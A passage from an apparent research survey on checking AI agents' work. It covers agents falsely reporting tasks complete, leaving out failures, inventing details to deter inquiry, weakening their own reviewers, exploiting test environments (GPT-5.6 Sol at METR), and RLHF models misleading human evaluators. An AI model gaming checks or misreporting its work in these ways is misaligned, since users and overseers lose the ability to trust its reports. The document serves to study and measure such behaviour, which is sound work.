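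Mittal and colleagues tested how well the complaints reflect experience by showing descriptions of the failures to 73 regular users of agents. How often participants had experienced each kind of failure was unrelated to how often Reddit users mentioned it (a correlation of 0.03). Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, so their answers are imprecise too. Participants rated more serious failures as harder to notice, and they rated misreported actions as both serious and hard to notice. If they are right, public complaints will underrepresent misreported actions.

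News stories about single cases have the same bias. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) repeats an account from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, about a user who gave Claude Code 80 files to check and fix. The agent reported finishing all 80, but the user found that it had opened only 11. The case closely resembles the false reviews in OverclaimBench and shows that such a report can reach a real user. But the story is second-hand, and it came to light only because that user checked.

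### Early stopping in Claude Code

In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group of the chip company AMD, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions. Nolan reports that she concluded the tool had become "lazy". Some of her evidence came from a stop hook, a script that runs when the agent tries to end its turn. Her script searched for phrases suggesting the agent was giving up early, avoiding responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission. The script found none in early March and about ten a day afterwards, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*.

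Only a small part of this seems to have been early stopping in the narrow sense. *Agent Scope Evasion*, an anonymous web page that breaks down 173 of these events, classifies 18 that way. In 73, the agent denied responsibility for a bug with phrases such as "not caused by my changes", and in 40 it asked whether to continue. A search for phrases also can't distinguish an agent that is avoiding work from one with a good reason to ask.

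Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the wider complaints about Claude Code to three causes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. From 26 March, a bug kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, the company added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt code quality. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April.

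The first change fits the timing of the rise in Laurenzo's data. The instruction to be brief, which Nolan mentions as a cause, can't explain the rise because Anthropic added it after Laurenzo published her audit. She also dated the start of the decline to around February, before any of the three changes. Anthropic doesn't discuss her sessions in its post, so it is unclear how much of what she saw was due to these changes.

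Still, the case shows that product settings, as well as the model, can affect how readily an agent continues. It also shows why records of real use are valuable, because, as Anthropic concedes, neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems at first.

### Detecting unfaithful claims automatically

Yang and colleagues also built a program, FaithDetector, that looks for unfaithful claims so that the user doesn't have to. It gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the agent's report and the records from before the report, but not the user's later objections. The model splits the report into claims and compares each one with the records, guided by the kinds of error the researchers had found in the challenged claims. It then gives a verdict with its evidence.

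The researchers tested it on the 2,356 claims from the random sample that they could settle. As a baseline, they gave GPT-6 Astra the same reports and records and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The counts in the table were calculated from the published rates.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
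| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged claims that are unfaithful, with recall, the share of unfaithful claims that the detector flags. Macro-F1 averages this score with the F1 score for faithful claims. A detector that never flagged anything would have a macro-F1 of about 44%.

In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the saved code loaded more items only when someone pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this error, which the simple request missed. Some of FaithDetector's false alarms occurred because it was too strict. For example, it rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards, although the command normally creates it.

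FaithDetector did much better than the LLM judges in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, where the best AUROC was 0.64. The AUROC of a yes-or-no verdict equals its balanced accuracy, which is about 0.92 for FaithDetector and 0.78 for the simple request. The simple request, which didn't include the list of error types, therefore achieved about half of the improvement over the older judges, though the comparison is rough because the data are different.

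A newer model probably explains some of that half, but the records also matter, because a coding transcript often contains the file, test output or error message that contradicts a claim, whereas the judges of customer-service conversations couldn't query the database. The test also left out the claims that are hardest to judge, those that couldn't be settled from the records.

FaithDetector's task was also different, since it checked whether each statement matched the records, while the older judges had to decide whether the whole task had succeeded. If an agent writes that all tests passed, the test output is enough to confirm it, even if the tests missed a bug. FaithDetector could therefore find that the records support every statement in a report on a program that doesn't work.

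The other half of the improvement came from FaithDetector's procedure, but the list of error types may not account for all of it, because the program also had to judge every claim separately, which the simple request didn't require. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their own annotations may share errors with the detector, which would make its score too high. They recommend using the detector to direct a reviewer to doubtful claims and the relevant evidence, and letting the reviewer make decisions such as whether to deploy the software.

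## How reliable people and test suites are as checkers

Human reviewers and test suites can both accept an agent's bad patch or reject a good one. How often each error happens determines how much of an apparent success is real.

### Checking answers under a time limit

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This rewards answers that look right to the people judging them, even when they are wrong.

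Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to spot. In one task, the small model Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, and they could consult the passage. In the other task, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one, during which they could run it and write their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

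For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar answers, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two models. The table shows how the evaluators' verdicts changed. Its last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
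|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely increased in any of the three experiments. On the two-option questions, the evaluators did only slightly better than a coin toss before the training, and worse than one after training with the task-specific reward. For the programs, if the model solves 20% of its tasks and the user rejects 10% of working programs, the formula for imperfect checkers implies that the share of accepted programs that work would fall from 43% before the training to 32% after it.

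The evaluators were at least as careful with programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. But before the training, a wrong program usually failed the evaluator's first test, while afterwards some wrong programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. In the question task, its arguments contradicted themselves less often, and its invented evidence, such as statistics, was more convincing.

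### A disputed result

The models were small, and the programming experiment didn't train on human approval directly. In a pilot, people had written about 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). But it also trained the model on the kind of check that the evaluators later used.

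Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They argue that many of the findings may be due to major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and let the model easily earn rewards without doing the task properly. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They didn't rerun the other two experiments, so those results could still hold, but the study is now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading.

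Even before RLHF, evaluators accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers in the table's last column, and these rates depend less on how the researchers carried out the training. In newer models too, a rise in approval could come from better answers or from more convincing ones, and telling which requires a separate check of correctness. In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correctness itself. Its answers improved, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

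### Developers who overestimated the time saved

Users also judge whether an AI tool has helped them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this judgement in a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded how long each task took, including any changes after review.

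Before starting, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had shortened them by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts also predicted that AI would shorten the tasks, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they weren't bad at estimating time in general, but they overestimated how much AI helped. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so a developer who finished in 71 minutes with AI had no direct way of knowing that the task would have taken an hour without it.

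The trial measured how well people judge the benefit of AI, which is different from how well they judge a single answer. A developer can reject every faulty suggestion and still overestimate the time saved. These developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded all its changes and wrote the solution himself, so he kept bad code out of the project but lost the time he had spent with AI.

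METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Some developers found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

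Given the follow-up, the 19% slowdown is no longer a good estimate for current tools. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. But the follow-up didn't repeat the comparison between measured and believed time savings, so it isn't evidence for or against the finding that developers overestimated the benefit.

Other estimates of the benefit rely on users' reports. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that in March 2025 AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable, although the first trial measured a slowdown at about that time. The survey respondents and the trial participants did different work, and value isn't the same as speed, so both results could be right. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey, possibly because they had in mind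 the earlier gap between belief and measurement.

### What people say about their checking

In the first trial, 75% of the developers reported that they read every line of AI-written code. In screen recordings of 44 tasks, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, or about 11 minutes of a two-hour task. Both figures could be accurate if the AI wrote only a small part of the code. Neither figure measures how many errors the developers found. The trial had only 16 developers, all working on large projects with strict standards, so the 75% is weak evidence of how most users check AI-written code.

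Self-reports are weak evidence of how carefully people check for other reasons too. Someone who says "I read every line" may be describing a rule they try to follow and forgetting the times they were in a hurry. The same developers misjudged how AI affected their working time, so they may also misjudge how carefully they review its code.

A report that someone checks AI output, even if accurate, doesn't show that the checking works. Wen and colleagues' evaluators all checked the answers and got extra pay for judging them correctly, but they still accepted many wrong ones. A stronger study would give people AI output with known errors during their ordinary work and count how many they catch.

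### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

Developers often rely on tests because they don't have time to read all the code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared tests with human review on 18 tasks from two of the projects in the first trial. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not seen the projects' own tests, passed them in 38% of its runs. METR then reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's code.

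Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests, so the contrast between 38% and zero is less striking than it seems. One of the four didn't do what the task required. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to get one of these four ready. The original developers took 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch, so about a third of the work remained.

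In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written patches for problems from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. It didn't tell the maintainers who had written which patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their own projects had already merged all of them. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34%, for example, became 50%. Before the adjustment, the share of problems with an acceptable patch was 35 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. After it, the gap was still about 24 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

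The adjustment is only as accurate as the 68% figure. The maintainers may have accepted some of the human patches because they recognised them. If so, the true figure would be lower, and the adjusted gap between tests and maintainers would be smaller.

Test errors also explain only part of the gap. Some of the rejected patches were false positives, which passed the tests but didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked, but maintainers rejected them because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Such a patch would satisfy a user who only wants a program to stop crashing, even though the maintainers considered the task unfinished. The agents also had only one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their code after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

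### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also make models look worse than they are. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

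The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular implementation. In one case, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for something that isn't in the description. For example, one description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a patch that fixed three.

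The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that models often failed. It found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the 362 it didn't audit. If these 82 were impossible to solve, no model could score above about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

But some models solved problems that should have been almost impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31. In one case, the task didn't mention a required setting, but GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some problems, so they had probably seen those problems in training. The benchmark's unfair tests therefore lower scores, while remembered solutions raise them, partly by supplying the details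 those tests require.

METR found far fewer wrongly rejected patches. Its maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests and found acceptable ones for only 1 of 27 problems. This is partly because they applied a stricter standard, under which a patch that worked but was badly written would not have counted. Patches rejected by an unfair test may also have had other faults. The sample of 27 problems is also small.

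OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew this advice after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents and a researcher who checked their findings judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while panels of five engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. To explain the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues measured on this benchmark, 52–71% of tasks would have to be wrongly marked as failures, which is well above OpenAI's estimate.

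Many of the faults were again overly strict tests or missing requirements, but some tests covered too little and could let an incomplete solution pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%, the largest difference between the two reviews.

Models can sometimes pass broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would reach only 70%, so at least 10% of all the tasks must be broken ones that the model passed. Weak tests may have accepted incomplete solutions to some of these, and the model may have guessed or remembered the missing requirement in others, but the score alone doesn't show which happened.

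OpenAI has an interest in blaming its models' failures on faulty tests. But its audits also found faults that make models look better, and some of the evidence that models remembered solutions came from OpenAI's own models.

### When an agent exploits the test

An agent can also pass a test by exploiting a weakness in it. This affected METR's (2026) attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task didn't allow, for example to find out the contents of the hidden tests or the expected answer.

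The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs.

| Cheating runs count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| No result (left out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

How cheating is counted can change the result a lot. Suppose an agent passes six of ten long tasks but cheats on four of those six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the cheating runs are excluded and 60% if cheating counts as success. At 60%, the agent still succeeds more than half the time on the longest tasks, so METR has to extrapolate to estimate the task length at which its success rate would drop to 50%. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the second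 row is so wide.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Even the 11.3 hours could be too high if METR counted some undetected cheating runs as successes.

METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. OpenAI supplied those scores and had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

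### Which errors inflate apparent success

False positives raise the measured success rate and false negatives lower it, but which effect is larger depends on how good the model is. In the earlier notation, a model that solves a task with probability p appears to solve it with probability

p(1 − n) + (1 − p)f,

where n is the share of right answers that the checker rejects and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Apparent success is too high whenever (1 − p)f is greater than pn.

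If a test suite accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, a model that really solves 20% of its tasks will score 26%, and one that solves 80% will score 74%. The weaker model's score is too high because it gives the tests more wrong answers to accept, and the stronger model's is too low because it gives them more right answers to reject. This fits Stroebl and colleagues' finding that false positives were more common with weaker models. It may also help explain why OpenAI, which had already tried to remove unfair tests in 2024, stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores only after the best score reached about 80%. Real error rates also vary from task to task, so a single correction can't fix a benchmark score.

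When a user can ask again, checkers' mistakes are more likely to inflate apparent success overall, because wrongly rejecting a working patch often only causes a delay. A benchmark that allows one attempt records the same mistake as a failure.

Two of the problems described here would remain even if every verdict were correct. A model that has memorized a published solution can produce a patch that works, but this is weak evidence of how it would do on a new problem. And a developer can end up with good code while wrongly believing that AI saved them time.

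## Case reports from research and mathematics

An open research question has no test suite or recorded answer, so an expert has to read the work and decide whether it succeeds, which can take days. Much of the evidence about AI systems at the edge of their ability therefore comes from a few closely examined cases.

A case can prove that something happens and show in detail how, but not how often, partly because people tend to report the striking cases. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) states the usual claim about AI in mathematics in a deliberately vague form: some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will manage some research tasks with some rate of success. A well-documented case can specify the tool, the expense, the supervision and the task, but not the rate. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) deals with this by testing models on a random sample of human mathematicians'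 conjectures, so failures count too.

### Long projects with Claude

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He often leaves agents to work on large projects without supervision.

On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly skipped parts and then reported that it had finished. It tended to skip the harder parts, especially if nobody would immediately notice they were missing. It listed at length what it had done, sometimes with check marks, and played down or left out the rest. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often, which Greenblatt attributes mostly to its larger context window.

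In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for something, and to make it interruptible. The model wrote new versions of most functions, but the program went on using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its report, the model described the old functions as kept for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said that it hadn't.

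Greenblatt also had separate copies of the model review the work. They assessed simple cases reasonably well if he told them not to trust existing descriptions. On harder projects, they sometimes judged the work successful because of the write-up, occasionally even when he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. When the working agent launched the reviewer itself, its instructions sometimes made the review milder. Runs that cheated could get higher ratings despite achieving less, because they looked better. This agrees with the experiments in which LLM judges gave too much weight to confident closing messages, although Greenblatt gives few figures for how often these problems occurred.

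### Asking whether the work is finished

When Greenblatt asked "did you complete the full instructions?", the model typically answered at once that it had not. Models also left other problems unmentioned until he asked. One reported that it had finished setting up some new machines, although the setup script had printed errors. When he later asked why the machines didn't work properly, it answered that the script had failed. Another model built a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away an intermediate answer. It showed him a neat sample without comment, then identified the flaw as soon as he asked whether there were any issues.

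In the case of the failed script, the model already had the information in its transcript but left it out of its report. The case of the flawed questions is less clear, because the model may have noticed the flaw only when he asked. The question can also act as a cue, as "Are you sure?" does when a user asks it only after wrong answers. Greenblatt mentions that models sometimes took a request to look for issues as a hint that there was one. Once, a model repeatedly asked him where the issue was when there was none. As with "Are you sure?", the control is to ask the question after both finished and unfinished projects.

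Greenblatt tried to automate the question with a script that stopped the agent from ending its run until it had declared, in a set sentence, that it had completed the task and gone through a checklist. The agent sometimes wrote the sentence when it wasn't true. In Sethi and colleagues' study, a required status line had removed nearly all dishonest answers, but there the model could write "FAILED" and carry on. Greenblatt's agent had to claim success in order to stop, which gave it a reason to make a false claim. He estimates that prompts and reviews tailored to the problem resolved about 80% of one aspect of it and 50% of another.

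He acknowledges that his projects are unusual. They are very hard, difficult to check and often run for a long time without a person involved, and he expects fewer of these problems when someone works closely with the model on ordinary programming. He often can't tell whether a model was misleading him or couldn't do better. He gives about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour will be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it will have almost disappeared. Both forecasts run to April 2027 and concern tasks as hard for the models of that time as his were for Opus 4.6. He thinks similar problems are very likely to persist in work on which experts often disagree.

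### Replies to Greenblatt

Several people commented with their own observations on the forum version of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. One Claude Code user wrote that, several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke something and then called the failing test a "pre-existing failure", almost always without checking whether the test had failed before. This user had never seen it either finish a change that affected more than about 100 places in the code or report that the change was unfinished.

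A commenter addressed as Sam accepted the observations but thought that Greenblatt's way of working produced the behaviour more reliably than most uses do. He considered it less worrying than deliberate deception, partly because current models generally admit their mistakes when asked directly. Another commenter answered with a case from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, in which a version of Claude Mythos Preview had never started part of a task. When the user asked about the delay, the model invented technical details and discouraged the user from looking into it. The case shows that models don't always admit a problem when asked, though Sam pointed out that the examples in that part of the card came from various versions of the model, which may not include the final one.

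One commenter heard from a company supplying Anthropic with training tasks that Anthropic had introduced rules against some of these behaviours before Greenblatt published his account. The commenter also found that Opus 4.7, released a few days after the account, was better about completing the whole task. This is one user's impression, but it fits Greenblatt's expectation that the more visible problems will improve first.

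### Two unpublished research questions

Greenblatt was both the user and the judge of his projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) brought in outside experts as judges. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' results.

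Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each of two questions, $3,000 of credit for model use, and access to graphics processors and the web. It did nearly all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. It produced a complete paper for each question, but the authors rejected both.

One task was to design an alarm that goes off when a model's predictions from tables of data become less accurate because new data differ from the old. The alarm had to use the model's internal workings. The agent tried a handful of internal signals, found that none did better than methods that ignore the internals, and concluded that no internal signal would help. It also recommended a simple alarm of its own, which it reported did better than two established methods.

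Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, objected that the failure of a few signals can't show that none works. The agent's alarm seemed to be identical to one published method or part of another. It beat the established methods only because of artificial changes to the data, and its AUROC fell from 0.76 on artificial changes to 0.60 on real ones. He gave the paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject.

The other question was whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits separately. The agent reported that repeated training for the same trait changed the weights in similar directions, while the changes for different traits had little in common. David Africa, an author of the original paper on this question, gave the agent's work 2 out of 6. He found that the agent seemed to have picked its five main traits by hand and that the results didn't extend to a set of ten.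 He also thought the main measure might be circular, since the agent had trained the model on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait.

### Agents that knew their papers fell short

Both agents had evidence that they hadn't succeeded. A reviewing subagent, which saw only the finished paper and a review form, did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision and identified many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a new approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI review tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Both ended with more than half of their credit unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

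These agents reported their work more honestly than those Greenblatt describes. At the original deadline, they said their own review was a "Weak Reject" and listed what they would do with more time, so the researchers gave them another day. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the finished papers hid or misrepresented experiments. Subagents invented or misreported results in five instances, but the main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five. The agents used a newer model than Greenblatt's and had to compare their work with an explicit standard. Either difference could explain why they admitted falling short.

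The reviewing subagent correctly rejected both papers, but this is weak evidence that it can recognise good research, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. It was also too generous, mostly choosing "Weak Reject" for papers that the authors rejected outright. A better test would include some good papers and count how many the subagent accepted.

Two questions are too few to show how often agents fail at research. The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core researchers are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near, which they acknowledge could have influenced the design. However, Nguyen's main objection doesn't depend on taste or on knowing who wrote the paper. Kirgis and colleagues repeated his question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent program. That agent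 also reported a negative result honestly and rejected its own drafts when it reviewed them.

The study required each agent to produce a paper, so an agent that had not found a method could not simply report that. Kirgis and colleagues think this may have encouraged the agent working on the alarm to turn its failures into a claim that no such alarm could exist.

Blind peer review would have avoided the authors' possible bias, but it is a much less reliable check. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only those that are accepted. The team behind an earlier project, AI Scientist-v2, disclosed that it had submitted three papers to a workshop, one of which scored above the acceptance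 threshold.

### Ten problems without an answer key online

Mathematics should be a better case for AI systems, because experts usually agree on whether a proof is valid. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research that they had solved, but whose solutions they had not yet published. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that human experts would have to judge the answers, because a question can have several valid proofs or counterexamples.

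The researchers tried many of the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, which struggled when given only one attempt. They expected that they could get better answers by replying to the systems or running the questions again, but they chose to do neither, which kept their own knowledge of the solutions out of the test.

The public had no such restriction. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) records that a person called Joe spent about 48 hours directing two copies of Claude, with OpenAI's Codex as the checker. He chose which problem to start with and when to move on. The paper describes the first problem as solved within 30 minutes, but that was the participants' own verdict. The organisers didn't grade any of the public's answers or verify how much people had helped, so the first round can't show what the systems could do alone.

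In the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran the systems themselves. They gave ten new problems to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and to three programs that academic teams had built around public models. Nobody could intervene once a system had started. Thirty mathematicians then refereed the answers, at least two per answer, without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A gap in the proof counted as minor if the referee was confident enough in an expert's ability to repair it that nobody would need to check the repair.

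At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. This figure measures coverage across four systems, much as Brown and colleagues measured it across repeated tries, and it depends on referees to find the good answers. Since three systems solved Problem 2, solving seven problems requires only nine good answers out of 39. A mathematician with access to one system and no referees would have been in a much weaker position. The result also isn't a success rate for research problems in general, because the organisers kept only problems that several other models had failed to solve in 30 minutes.

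The table shows three of the problems, with the contributors' own accounts of how hard they were.

| | Difficulty for people | Result for the AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 2, discrete geometry | Fairly quick for a good graduate student who knows the contributor's earlier proof, possibly years for anyone else | Three systems solved it by adapting that earlier proof |
| Problem 4, metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of the contributor's working time | No system made substantial progress |
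| Problem 5, random processes | Four to five weeks for three specialists | One system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees |

How long people had taken to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. A user can't assume that an answer is right just because the problem seems easier than one the system has already solved.

According to the referees, the answers tended to explain routine steps in great detail and pass over the hardest ones. Some asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", and some cited papers that didn't contain the result. A careful proof of the easy parts can make the whole proof look reliable, so a reader who checks a few steps at random may miss the gap. Several answers to Problem 2 also copied wording and labels from the contributor's earlier paper without citing it. These answers could still pass, because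 the organisers had told referees not to fail a correct and comprehensible proof for its exposition or citations.

### An invalid proof from a system that checks itself

Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, writes a proof, checks it, corrects it and repeats, using web search to look up theorems and avoid inventing references (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026). This loop doesn't guarantee a valid result. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines two of Aletheia's answers to Problem 7 of the first round, a question about the geometry of certain symmetry groups. One was valid. The other contained two proofs, but the first had a well-hidden fatal error and the second depended on the first.

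The study used these answers to test an automatic checker based on GPT-5.4. Both the invalid answer and the question relied on a convention that specialists take for granted but that doesn't hold in general, so a checker could easily reject the answer for the wrong reason. The researchers therefore removed the second proof and stated the convention explicitly before testing whether the checker could find the real error. This is a reasonable way to study one skill, but the researchers already knew where the error was and had removed the distractions, so success on the edited proof would be weaker evidence that the checker could have handled the original.

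*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested automatic checkers on answers from the second round of First Proof. The checkers could search the web, so the researchers blocked the First Proof website, where the referees' reports were available, and inspected the list of sites the checkers had visited. On the organisers' advice, they left out the proofs from one of the four systems because each contained many errors.

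### What Lean certifies

A proof written in Lean avoids most of this work, because a phrase can't replace the hardest step. Lean is a sound verifier, so a system can also keep trying as long as its budget allows.

Lean's verification applies only to the statement that someone has written in Lean. Suppose a mathematician wants to know whether the cubes of two positive whole numbers can add up to another cube. They can't, but if the formal version allows zero, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution, and Lean will correctly accept a proof that such cubes exist. A person has to notice that the formal statement differs from the mathematician's question. Proofs in prose can also address the wrong problem, and *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* added a separate step to check that each proof addressed the assigned one.

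Even rare mistakes of this kind can matter a lot on hard problems. Suppose 100 open problems are stated in Lean, and five have a loophole that makes them easy. If a system proves those five and two of the other 95, Lean accepts seven proofs, but five of them don't answer the intended question. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar effect with weak tests, where most accepted solutions to the hardest exercises were wrong.

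People also have to establish whether a result is new and explain what it means. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that an AI system called Aristotle solved one of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a proof written in Lean. The paper describes it as the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution known. Lean could confirm the proof, but only a literature search could support the claim that nobody had solved the problem before. The formal proof was also hard to read, so the author wrote an ordinary version with substantial help from ChatGPT and checked it by hand as carefully as he would his own work before submitting it to a journal. Lean had not checked this version, so its accuracy depended on his review.

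### Reporting that there is no answer

A system that can't solve a problem can still be useful if it says so, because nobody then has to read a bad proof. In the second round of First Proof, the four systems submitted 39 of a possible 40 answers, and a technical fault caused the one omission. All four submitted an answer to Problem 4, though none had made substantial progress on it, and at least two experts had to read each attempt. The rules asked for ten solutions from each system, which may have discouraged the systems from declining.

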